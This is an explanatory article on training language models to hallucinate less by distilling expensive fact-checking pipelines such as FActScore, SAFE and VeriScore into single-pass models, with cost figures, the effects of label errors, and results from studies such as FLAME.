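# Distilling expensive truthfulness checks into single-pass language models

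## Moving truth-checking from answering to training

Distilling truthfulness checks trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make fewer false statements. Several procedures already catch falsehoods after a model has written them, such as by looking up each statement in a reference source, but they require extra computation for every answer. With distillation, developers run the procedure only during training. They check a few thousand practice answers, use the results to adjust the model, and then let it answer without checks.

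### One biography written three ways

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the request "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma" as a worked example. A model that answers directly writes the whole biography in a single call. The sample biography describes Ma as a flutist born in 1951. He is a cellist born in 1955, and the biography's wording gives no sign of either error.

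To catch such errors, a developer can use a program that looks up every claim in an answer, where a claim is a short statement that is true or false by itself. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports how much work one such program, VeriScore, does on an average answer of 14 sentences. VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract 23 claims, runs 23 web searches, and makes 23 more model calls to judge each claim against the search results. This takes about 100 seconds and only grades the answer. Correcting the answer takes at least one more call. Short answers take less work to check, but still far more than they take to write. The search-based grader in *SAGE* (2025) uses ten model calls, three searches and about 27 seconds on one short answer.

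Tian and colleagues had Llama-1, a small model from Meta, write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They scored every biography by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and trained the model to favor the higher-scoring biography in each pair. The trained model then wrote biographies of 59 people who had not appeared in the training, each in a single call with no search. It averaged 3.8 false claims per biography, compared with 12.2 for the same model without this training step, and true claims rose slightly, from 13.8 to 14.8.

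| Way of answering | Model calls per answer | Web searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1 | 0 |
| With each claim looked up | 38 (1 to write, 14 to extract claims, 23 to judge them) | 23 |
| By a model trained on earlier lookups | 1 | 0 |

The last row leaves out the 2,960 training biographies that Tian and colleagues had to check once, before the trained model answered anybody.

### Why a fluent model writes falsehoods

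A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. The numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities are its weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a vast body of existing text well. In fine-tuning, they adjust the same weights further using a much smaller set of examples, chosen to bring out a particular behavior such as following instructions. Neither stage adds a mechanism for comparing a sentence with the world. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that the same process produces accurate and invented content with equal fluency.

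Researchers call this invented content hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it as cases where "a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true." False sentences in the training text cause some of it, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining pushes a model toward hallucination even when every training sentence is correct. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has to have seen it in training, preferably more than once. In a simplified setting, they showed that the hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the pretrained model should get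 at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

The training objective adds to the problem. Suppose a model is asked where Yo-Yo Ma was born and nearly always writes "idk, probably Paris?" Tian and colleagues observe that this model is nearly always right, but pretraining penalizes it heavily whenever the source text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, is penalized less. So a pretrained model may give the right answer a fair share of the probability and still write a wrong one much of the time.

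### Checks, teachers and students

Source lookup is the most obvious checking procedure, but it requires a source that covers the topic. A developer can instead check for agreement among samples by asking a model the same question many times and trusting the most common answer. Tian and colleagues also tried this. They turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", drew 20 answers from the model, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. In self-questioning, the model checks its own draft. In the best-known version, Chain-of-Verification, which *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) describes briefly, the model writes an answer, writes follow-up questions about it, answers those and then revises. In debate, two copies of a model generate arguments for rival answers, and a person or another model judges them. In their basic forms, these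 three methods use no outside source, so any accuracy they add must come from information already in the models involved.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce directly what a teacher produces using more computation. The teacher may be a larger model or the student itself with a checking procedure attached. After training, the student answers closed-book, meaning from its weights alone, with no documents in the prompt. This is a handicap, since every small model tested in *NanoKnow* (2026) became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

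Developers have three main ways to pass the teacher's results to the student. In supervised training, they give the student a good answer and make each of its tokens more probable. In preference training, they give it two answers to the same prompt and make the better one more probable relative to the worse, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reward training, the student writes new answers during training, a program scores them, and the high-scoring ones become more probable. For example, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores an answer one if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents, and zero otherwise.

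### Where the idea comes from

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized knowledge distillation in 2015. They trained a small neural network, the student, to match the output probabilities of a large network or a group of networks, so that users could run the small one with less computation. Luo, Wang and colleagues write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (manuscript dated 2027) that in this classical form, the knowledge is ultimately stored in the student's weights.

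Two years later Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber replaced the larger teacher with a slower procedure. In their method, expert iteration, they trained a network to play the board game Hex by imitating a tree search, which looks ahead through many possible continuations. The search chose better moves than the network could choose without it, and the improved network then made the next round of search stronger. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a similar loop for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. A person working with many copies of an AI assistant answers better than one copy would (amplification), and developers then train a new assistant to give the group's answer in one step (distillation). The cycle repeats, so the scheme depends on each distillation losing little of the group's ability.

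In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea using the same language model as teacher and student. One task asked whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. Llama-2-70B-chat solved 56.1% of these puzzles when it answered directly and 77.2% when it first rephrased the question in a separate step. After training on its own results from the two-step method, it solved 75.7% by answering directly, using fewer than half as many tokens as the two-step method. The training did not work for complex mathematical reasoning.

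Whether a student model can learn to write a true biography depends on what its weights already hold, because a request for a biography, unlike a coin puzzle, doesn't contain all the information needed to answer it.

### Adding facts or choosing among them

Training on checked answers can add a fact that the weights lacked. It can also change which answer the model ranks highest without adding any facts. For example, the model might already give some probability to "cello" but more to "flute", and training reverses the order.

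Reversing the order only helps with facts that a model gets right only some of the time. One way to find them is to ask the same question with varied prompts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) does this and classes a fact as highly known if the model gets it right under every prompt and unknown if it never does, with two grades in between.

Models seem to store many facts that they can't readily recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage of the article leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, including two that reversed the direction (for example, "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"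 instead of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out some reasoning. This definition of knowing is strict. Pretraining data also almost always includes Wikipedia, so these figures can't be applied to a company's internal records or last week's news. For well-documented facts, though, models seem to have more trouble with recall than with storage.

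Half-knowing also appears when researchers control exactly what a model has read. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure before they could name it, and for a while their accuracy was well above chance at judging but close to zero at answering. This fits a general result from Kalai and colleagues that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. If a model can recognize a truth that it fails to produce, training could use its judgments to improve its answers.

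Adding facts and reordering candidates lead to different predictions about questions absent from training. Learning the cure for one invented disease teaches a student nothing about the cure for another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* makes the same point about isolated real facts, such as the capitals of states, where one example is unlikely to help with the next. If distillation works by adding facts, the student should improve on the facts in its training set and hardly at all elsewhere, and it might even get worse. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones and hallucinate more once they have learned them. In the experiments of *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model could also retrieve a newly learned fact through one form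 of question but fail through another.

If distillation instead teaches a habit of choosing well, that habit should carry over to people and topics absent from the training, as long as the model read about them in pretraining. The results for the 59 unseen people in the biography experiment support this account, since looking up facts about Mary Wollstonecraft cannot have taught Llama-1 anything about an unrelated person. The version that used agreement among samples is stronger evidence. Its scoring used no reference text, yet the share of true claims in biographies rose from 57% to 78%, compared with 81% for the version that used Wikipedia lookups. But the agreement version barely improved the score on medical questions, from 63% to 64%, and its biographies contained fewer true claims than before, averaging 10.6 instead of 13.8. Part of what the model learned was to leave things out, which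 can be a good choice but is different from getting more things right.

Choosing among a model's answers is also limited by which answers the model generates. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents cases in which a model ranks the correct answer above every incorrect candidate yet fails to generate it in 1,000 attempts. Preference and reward training usually work with a handful of answers that the student has written, so an answer that rare will almost never be among them. A developer could supply it from outside, but the training would then probably have more in common with teaching a new fact.

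### What survives, and what it costs

A model is accurate to the extent that its statements are true, and honest to the extent that they match its own best estimate of the truth, including how uncertain that estimate is. A confident lucky guess is accurate but not honest, and common tests reward it. Kalai and colleagues cite SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini by answering almost every question. However, o4-mini got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

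Whether distilling the checks is worthwhile depends on how much of the factuality they provide remains once they are gone, and whether the extra work per answer really disappears. The biography results do not show how much factuality remains, because Tian and colleagues compared their trained model with other ways of training and generating, but not with an untrained model after a lookup had removed its false claims.

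Counting one call per answer is accurate but can understate the cost. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained on fact-checked answers writes a long chain of reasoning before it replies. It answers in one call without searching, but the user pays for every token of that reasoning. The reasoning may well be worth the cost, since Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Training also costs money, which a developer recovers only after the model has given enough answers.

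## Checking claims against sources to label training data

People are good at checking answers for training data, but they are expensive. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers about $4 to check each machine-written biography, or roughly $2,000 for 505. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had three professional annotators compare each claim in chatbot answers with preselected web pages. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or $85 for an average-length answer. Even at $4 each, checking the 2,960 training biographies in the Yo-Yo Ma experiment would have cost nearly $12,000. Developers therefore mostly use automatic checkers, and the student learns from their verdicts, including the wrong ones.

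### From an answer to a score

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist who was born in Paris in 1951." A language model first splits it into three claims: Ma is a flutist, he was born in Paris, and he was born in 1951. A search tool fetches passages about each claim from Wikipedia or the web. A language model then judges whether the passages support each claim. They support only the birthplace, so the sentence scores one out of three. This score is called factual precision, the share of claims that are true, although in practice it measures the share that a source supports.

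Splitting text into separate claims is useful because true and false statements often share a sentence. Min and colleagues found both in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. But a claim can lose its original meaning when a program takes it out of context. In an example from Rajendhran and colleagues, an answer listed unpredictable weather among the difficulties of crossing a rainforest, and VeriScore extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, discuss the statement that Chuck Norris's 1968 karate victory solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without testing whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

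Showing the judging model the whole answer can help it tell what "he" or "the film" refers to, but it made all four of the small open models that Niwa and colleagues tested much less accurate. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labeled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, although it was instructed to judge only the target claim. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected. With a small judge, it is probably safer to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone and then hide the rest of the answer.

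The last step is to combine the verdicts. Precision alone favors answers that say very little, so VeriScore also counts how many supported claims an answer contains. If *S* of an answer's *C* claims are supported, and *K* is the median number of claims in answers to that kind of question, then:

- precision *P* = *S*/*C*
- recall *R* = *S*/*K*, capped at 1
- score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

With *K* = 20, an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.67. An answer with 24 claims, 18 of them supported, scores 0.82 despite its six unsupported claims. Precision would rank the first answer higher, so the choice of formula can determine which answer the student learns to imitate.

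### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore checks a biography against its subject's Wikipedia page. This takes little compute, but the page may not cover everything in the biography. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but FActScore rejects it because the information is on the film's page, not Flaherty's.

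SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, checks that the claim is relevant, and then runs five searches on it by default. It extracts nearly every claim, including ones such as "3.2 is a number." Song and colleagues found that it turned one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Trivial claims are easy to support, so they can raise an answer's score without making it more accurate.

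VeriScore extracts only claims about events or states that an outside source could confirm, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. It reads neighboring sentences while extracting, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. It then runs one search per claim. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. Running it on 400 answers by prompting GPT-4 models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, so Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do the same work. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure of factuality.

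### Cheaper checkers

Checkers can save money by trying the cheap source first. BAFE (Zhao and colleagues) looks up each claim in Wikipedia and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia does not support it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) applies the same idea to judging. A small classifier accepts claims that it rates as supported by the evidence with more than 99% confidence, and a larger model judges the rest. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) judges simple sentences whole and breaks up only the complicated ones.

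| Checker | Where it looks | Agreement with human judges | Cost or time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02; 40 seconds |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84% | $0.49; 29 minutes |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07; 7 minutes |
| VeriScore | One Google search per claim | 69% (scientific claims) | $2.60 with GPT-4 models; about 100 seconds with small ones |
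| VeriFastScore | One Google search per sentence | 0.80 correlation with VeriScore, not with people | 23 seconds |
| ElementCheck | One Google search per sentence, more for complicated ones | 81% (whole sentences) | 26 model calls and 21 searches |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable, since Zhao and colleagues tested those checkers on the same 786 claims from biographies. VeriScore's 69% comes from *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), where the human judges agreed with each other on only 72% of claims. The 69% may also be too high, because the judges worked mainly from the search results that VeriScore retrieved.

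Much of the delay comes from doing the steps one at a time. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen et al.) ran VeriScore's model calls and searches in parallel, cutting the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. This requires enough hardware to run many calls at once.

VeriFastScore uses distillation to reduce the work of checking claims. Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had labeled, to extract and judge all of an answer's claims in one call. The model reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave another 18% a different verdict, and missed 15%. The researchers warn that it may also have learned VeriScore's mistakes.

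*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced an even smaller checker, with 770 million parameters. When given a document to check claims against, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. This accuracy may not carry over to specialist subjects. In *FISCAL* (2025), a larger version of MiniCheck was only 59% accurate on financial claims, and 63% after training on financial examples.

Judging a claim is now cheap, and searching for evidence often costs more. In *DEER* (2025), GPT-5-mini judged 1,000 claims for $0.95 with 77% accuracy, and in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), verifying medical claims with GPT cost about half a cent per claim. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that checking an article can cost over 20 cents, while the cheapest models can write one for a tenth of a cent. It also estimates that web searches account for about two-thirds of checking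 costs.

### Choosing sources and defining an error

Min and colleagues define a claim as supported if a source that users trust supports it, rather than if it is true in an absolute sense. The developer therefore has to choose the source. Wikipedia is cheap and fairly consistent, and can sometimes replace a web search with little loss. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia to save money, and its counts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The open web covers more but includes unreliable pages. Niwa and colleagues searched the web but kept only results from 1,397 vetted domains, such as those of government agencies, newspapers and listed companies.

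The developer also has to decide how to label claims that the sources neither support nor contradict. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. So the error rate was either 3% or 45%, depending on whether the inconclusive claims count as false.

VeriScore counts a claim as an error if the search results neither support nor contradict it. This penalizes true details that the search missed, and could teach a student model to leave out anything obscure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen et al.) counts only contradictions as errors, so it misses fabrications too obscure for any source to contradict. VeriScore's stricter rule makes more sense when the source is nearly complete. If neither the actress Julia Faye's Wikipedia page nor the page for the 1934 film *Cleopatra*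 mentions the other, she probably wasn't in it. A lack of search results is much weaker evidence against a claim like "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era," which VeriScore rejected.

Chen and colleagues give one verdict on the whole answer, which avoids errors from splitting it into claims and let their training system process answers two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. But this method penalizes long answers. If an answer contains 23 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, there is only a 31% chance that they all are. A single verdict also can't distinguish a biography that is two-thirds right from one that is one-tenth right, so claim scores are more useful for training the student to prefer the better of two flawed answers.

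However, claim scores usually give every claim equal weight, including claims that don't directly address the user's question. In the answers Niwa and colleagues collected, only a quarter of the claims did. All six models they tested were less accurate on these direct claims than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5, for example, was right about 67% of the direct claims and 77% of the supplementary ones. A developer who looks only at a checker's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

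### How label errors limit the student

Suppose a model writes 2,000 claims, of which 1,500 (75%) are true. A checker passes 90% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones, so it passes 1,350 true claims and 75 false ones. About 5% of the passed claims are false. A student that learned to reproduce the passed claims perfectly would therefore be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 25% for the original model, and training it longer on the same labels would not lower that rate.

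The limit depends on how many claims were true to begin with. This checker is six times as likely to pass a true claim as a false one (90% divided by 15%), so a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by six, from 3 to 1 to 18 to 1, for example. The starting odds are much worse for rare subjects. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. At 16%, nearly half of the claims this checker passed would be false.

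| Claims that are true before checking | Passed claims that are false | Rejected claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 69% |
| 75% | 5% | 26% |
| 50% | 14% | 11% |
| 16% | 47% | 2% |

The top row has the opposite problem, because most of the claims that the checker rejects are true. A strong model writing short answers may well start at about this row's precision, since Zhao and colleagues measured 94.5% precision in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies. A student trained to avoid the rejected claims would then lose mainly correct details. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar effect in citation-checking programs, whose warnings become less reliable when fewer citations are wrong.

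The checker in this example agrees with the truth on 89% of claims, the same rate at which BAFE agrees with people. But a checker with high agreement can still pass most unsupported claims. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, judge sentences using one search each, its verdicts were 79% accurate, but most of the sentences were supported, and it caught only 16% of those that weren't. Giving it 20 search results instead of ten reduced the share it caught to 11%, perhaps because the extra results were mostly noise. Searching again for the doubtful parts raised the share to 52%.

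GPT-5.1 with the full ElementCheck method caught 80% of unsupported sentences but rejected a third of the supported ones. At those rates, if 75% of sentences were supported before checking, about 9% of the sentences that passed would be unsupported. With GPT-4o-mini and a single search, the share would be 23%. Some of these would be unconfirmed rather than false, but 5% still looks optimistic for an ordinary checker.

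A checker can also measure a model's average precision well but label individual claims poorly. Min and colleagues built one version of FActScore whose average was within two percentage points of the human result for two of three models, because the unsupported claims it passed and the supported claims it rejected roughly canceled out. A version that used ChatGPT as the judge labeled individual claims more accurately but gave less accurate averages for those two models, since it mostly erred by passing unsupported claims. For training labels, accuracy on individual claims usually matters more.

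The effect of a labeling error depends on what the student is meant to learn. Scattered errors should partly cancel across thousands of examples if the student is learning a general habit, such as leaving out dates when its confidence is low, but they won't if it is learning new facts. When a checker passes the wrong birth year for a little-known violinist, there may be no other training example to correct it.

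### Errors that more labels do not fix

Random errors matter less as the developer adds examples, but a gap in the source produces the same wrong verdict every time. For example, FActScore would reject the claim about Taylor Hackford in every biography of Lanny Flaherty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* avoids some of these errors by dropping any training question for which the search finds fewer than three usable pages, but this probably also removes many of the obscure subjects on which models make the most mistakes.

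Labels also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues classed 46% of their questions as having answers that can change, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, so they attached a date to every label. A student model trained on an answer without its date will keep repeating that answer after it is outdated, until someone retrains the model.

Sources can also be wrong, and consulting several helps only if they did not copy from each other. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia sentence saying that Sajid Nadiadwala won several awards for his directing debut, *Kick*, while a table on Wikipedia listed only one. The incorrect sentence cited a news article that did not support it. A checker that retrieved the sentence but not the table would accept the false claim, as would one that found web pages repeating it.

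Claims can also be checked without sources. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) train small classifiers to estimate whether a claim is true from a language model's internal activity as it processes the claim. This avoids search delays and missing pages, but a checker that learned from much the same text as the student may share its misconceptions. Models also seem to check claims poorly from knowledge alone. On the benchmark that Niwa and colleagues built, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.55 and 0.60 out of 1 without sources, and 0.77 and 0.75 when given the relevant passage.

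An answer can mislead without containing a false claim. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she was declared illegitimate and removed from the succession, but not how she was restored to it and became queen. The biography's factual precision is high because its flaw is an omission.

Exaggeration is also difficult to label, because people disagree about when it becomes falsehood. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. The developer has to choose which standard the student model will learn, because collecting more labels would not settle whether GPT-5.2 or the annotator was right.

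## Fine-tuning on verified answers

Once a developer has checked a set of answers, the simplest way to use them is to discard the ones that failed and train the student to reproduce the rest. This is ordinary supervised training. Welleck (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, sums up its aim as learning to "imitate" the examples. For a prompt *x* and a checked answer with tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

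loss = −[log *p*(*y₁* | *x*) + log *p*(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) + … + log *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₙ₋₁*)]

Each *p* is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the checked answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the answer begins "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist" and the student gives "cellist" a probability of 0.3. If the word is one token, its loss is 1.2, which falls to 0.1 once the probability reaches 0.9. Tokens that already have a high probability add almost nothing to the loss, so most of it comes from tokens with a low probability.

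This formula has no term for truth, so the check affects training only by deciding which answers go into the training set. As in pretraining, the loss also penalizes true alternatives. Raising the probability of "cellist" lowers that of "musician", which is also true, as well as that of "flutist", which is false. When the checked answer gives a birth year, training makes "I don't know" less likely, along with wrong years.

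### How true answers can teach guessing

Suppose every biography in the training set gives the correct birth year, but the student has never read anything about half of the people. It can't predict their birth years, but it can learn that a year comes next. If 40 years are equally plausible, the student's best strategy for these people is to always write a year, giving each of the 40 an equal chance. When asked about someone else it has never read about, it will state a year and be wrong 39 times out of 40, even though every year in its training data was correct.

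Leo Gao made the general argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behavior cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations. If *h* is a fact that the demonstrator knew and the imitator doesn't, the imitator's probability for a text *x* is the sum of *P*(*h*) × *P*(*x* | *h*) over every possible *h*. Sampling from that sum is equivalent to guessing a value for *h* and then writing as confidently as if the model had observed it. Gao added that nothing in the output reveals that the model guessed.

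John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. As The Decoder reported, Schulman compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from it. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to report what is in the graph. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to produce a title whether or not the graph contains one.

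Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize that answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalize and learn to make things up. Goldberg argued that distillation has the same problem. A student that copies a larger model's answers will learn to make up answers to questions that only the larger model could answer, and may learn to decline questions that only the student could answer.

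A fact-check doesn't prevent this, because it compares the answer with sources, not with what the student has learned. It could make the problem worse if the checked answers come from a writer with access to those sources, since those answers will probably contain more details that the student never learned.

One of Goldberg's readers objected that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, it should store new facts, as pretraining does. Another pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which models hallucinated less after supervised training than before. Goldberg also assumed that developers can't tell which facts a model has already learned, which made his argument hard to test.

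### Sorting facts by what the student knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised the test that grades facts from highly known to unknown by varying the prompt. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time, and short questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They put each question to the model with ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four groups:

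| Group | Test | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so it had picked up only a few by then. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% at that point and 38.8% after 50 passes. Over the same interval, a model trained only on unknown facts dropped from 95.6% to 55.8% accuracy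 on highly known facts.

The harm grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. When a model learned unknown examples that made up a tenth of the training set, its test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning the same number of known examples raised it by about 0.7. The pattern also held, more weakly, for types of questions left out of training, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places could cause errors about who founded a company.

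Training on maybe-known facts worked best, giving 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for highly known facts. Nearly all of the gain came from maybe-known test questions, where accuracy rose from 60% to 70%. This suggests that supervised training can teach a model to choose better among answers it half knows, if the examples give it practice at doing so.

Gekhman and colleagues thought their results probably reflected a learned habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had proposed. Later experiments in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* point to a different cause. When the researchers updated all the weights of a small Qwen model, it learned 95% of the unknown facts, as Goldberg's reader had expected, but its accuracy on highly known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data fell by about 15 points from its peak.

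The researchers then taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The facts about realistically named places caused more forgetting as their number grew, while those about coded places caused almost none, even with a million new facts. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have caused equal forgetting in both cases. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly disrupt old ones that the model represents in a similar way. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

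These experiments don't rule out Schulman's explanation. They measured errors on questions the model used to get right, whereas his argument is mainly about questions it could never answer. The same training could plausibly cause both problems.

### FLAME and the better biographies that made a worse model

Short questions are easy to sort into known and unknown, but most answers that people want checked are longer. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) began with a pilot study on biographies, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had the pretrained model write ten biographies for each of 495 people in two ways, from memory and after receiving ten relevant Wikipedia passages. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and had both copies write biographies of 183 other people from memory. They also tried preference training on the same material.

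| Model | Claims supported | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised training on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised training on passage-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
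| Preference training, passage-assisted preferred to own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The passage-assisted biographies were more accurate, yet training on them produced the less accurate model. The difference was only 2.2 points in supervised training, which would be weak evidence alone, but it was 18 points in preference training, where the model learned to favor the passage-assisted biography over its own. Lin and colleagues argue that the passages supplied facts the model did not know, so it learned to write in similar detail without knowing the facts this required.

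The pilot did not test verified answers, because nobody removed the false claims from the passage-assisted biographies. If those biographies resembled the ones in the second row, nearly half of their claims were unsupported. Supervised training on the model's own biographies did not help either, and left the model slightly less accurate than the pretrained one.

The full FLAME method extends the idea to general instructions and uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Lin and colleagues started with 3,200 instructions and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. A model classified 1,013 instructions as needing factual knowledge. For each of these, the researchers replaced the human answer with ten that the pretrained model wrote after seeing five similar examples. They kept the human answers to the rest, such as a request for a story about a pig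 who goes to the moon.

Compared with training on human answers throughout, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and true ones from 21.1 to 19.9. The gain was smaller on a set of general factual instructions (38.6% to 41.4%), and there was none on a third test (54.4% to 54.2%). When Lin and colleagues mixed human and model answers for every instruction instead of separating the two kinds of instruction, the trained model followed instructions less well and was slightly less factual.

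FLAME then added preference training, with some pairs ranked by helpfulness and others by a fact-checker. In the final model's biographies, 47.9% of claims were supported, compared with 42.3% for a model that had the standard version of both stages. The two models followed instructions about equally well. However, the pretrained model scored 53.1% when given five example biographies in its prompt. Its biographies were much shorter, with an average of 15.3 true claims compared with the final model's 25.9, but the comparison suggests that FLAME mostly reduced the accuracy lost in fine-tuning rather than making the model more accurate than it was before.

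### Removing claims that the student cannot recall

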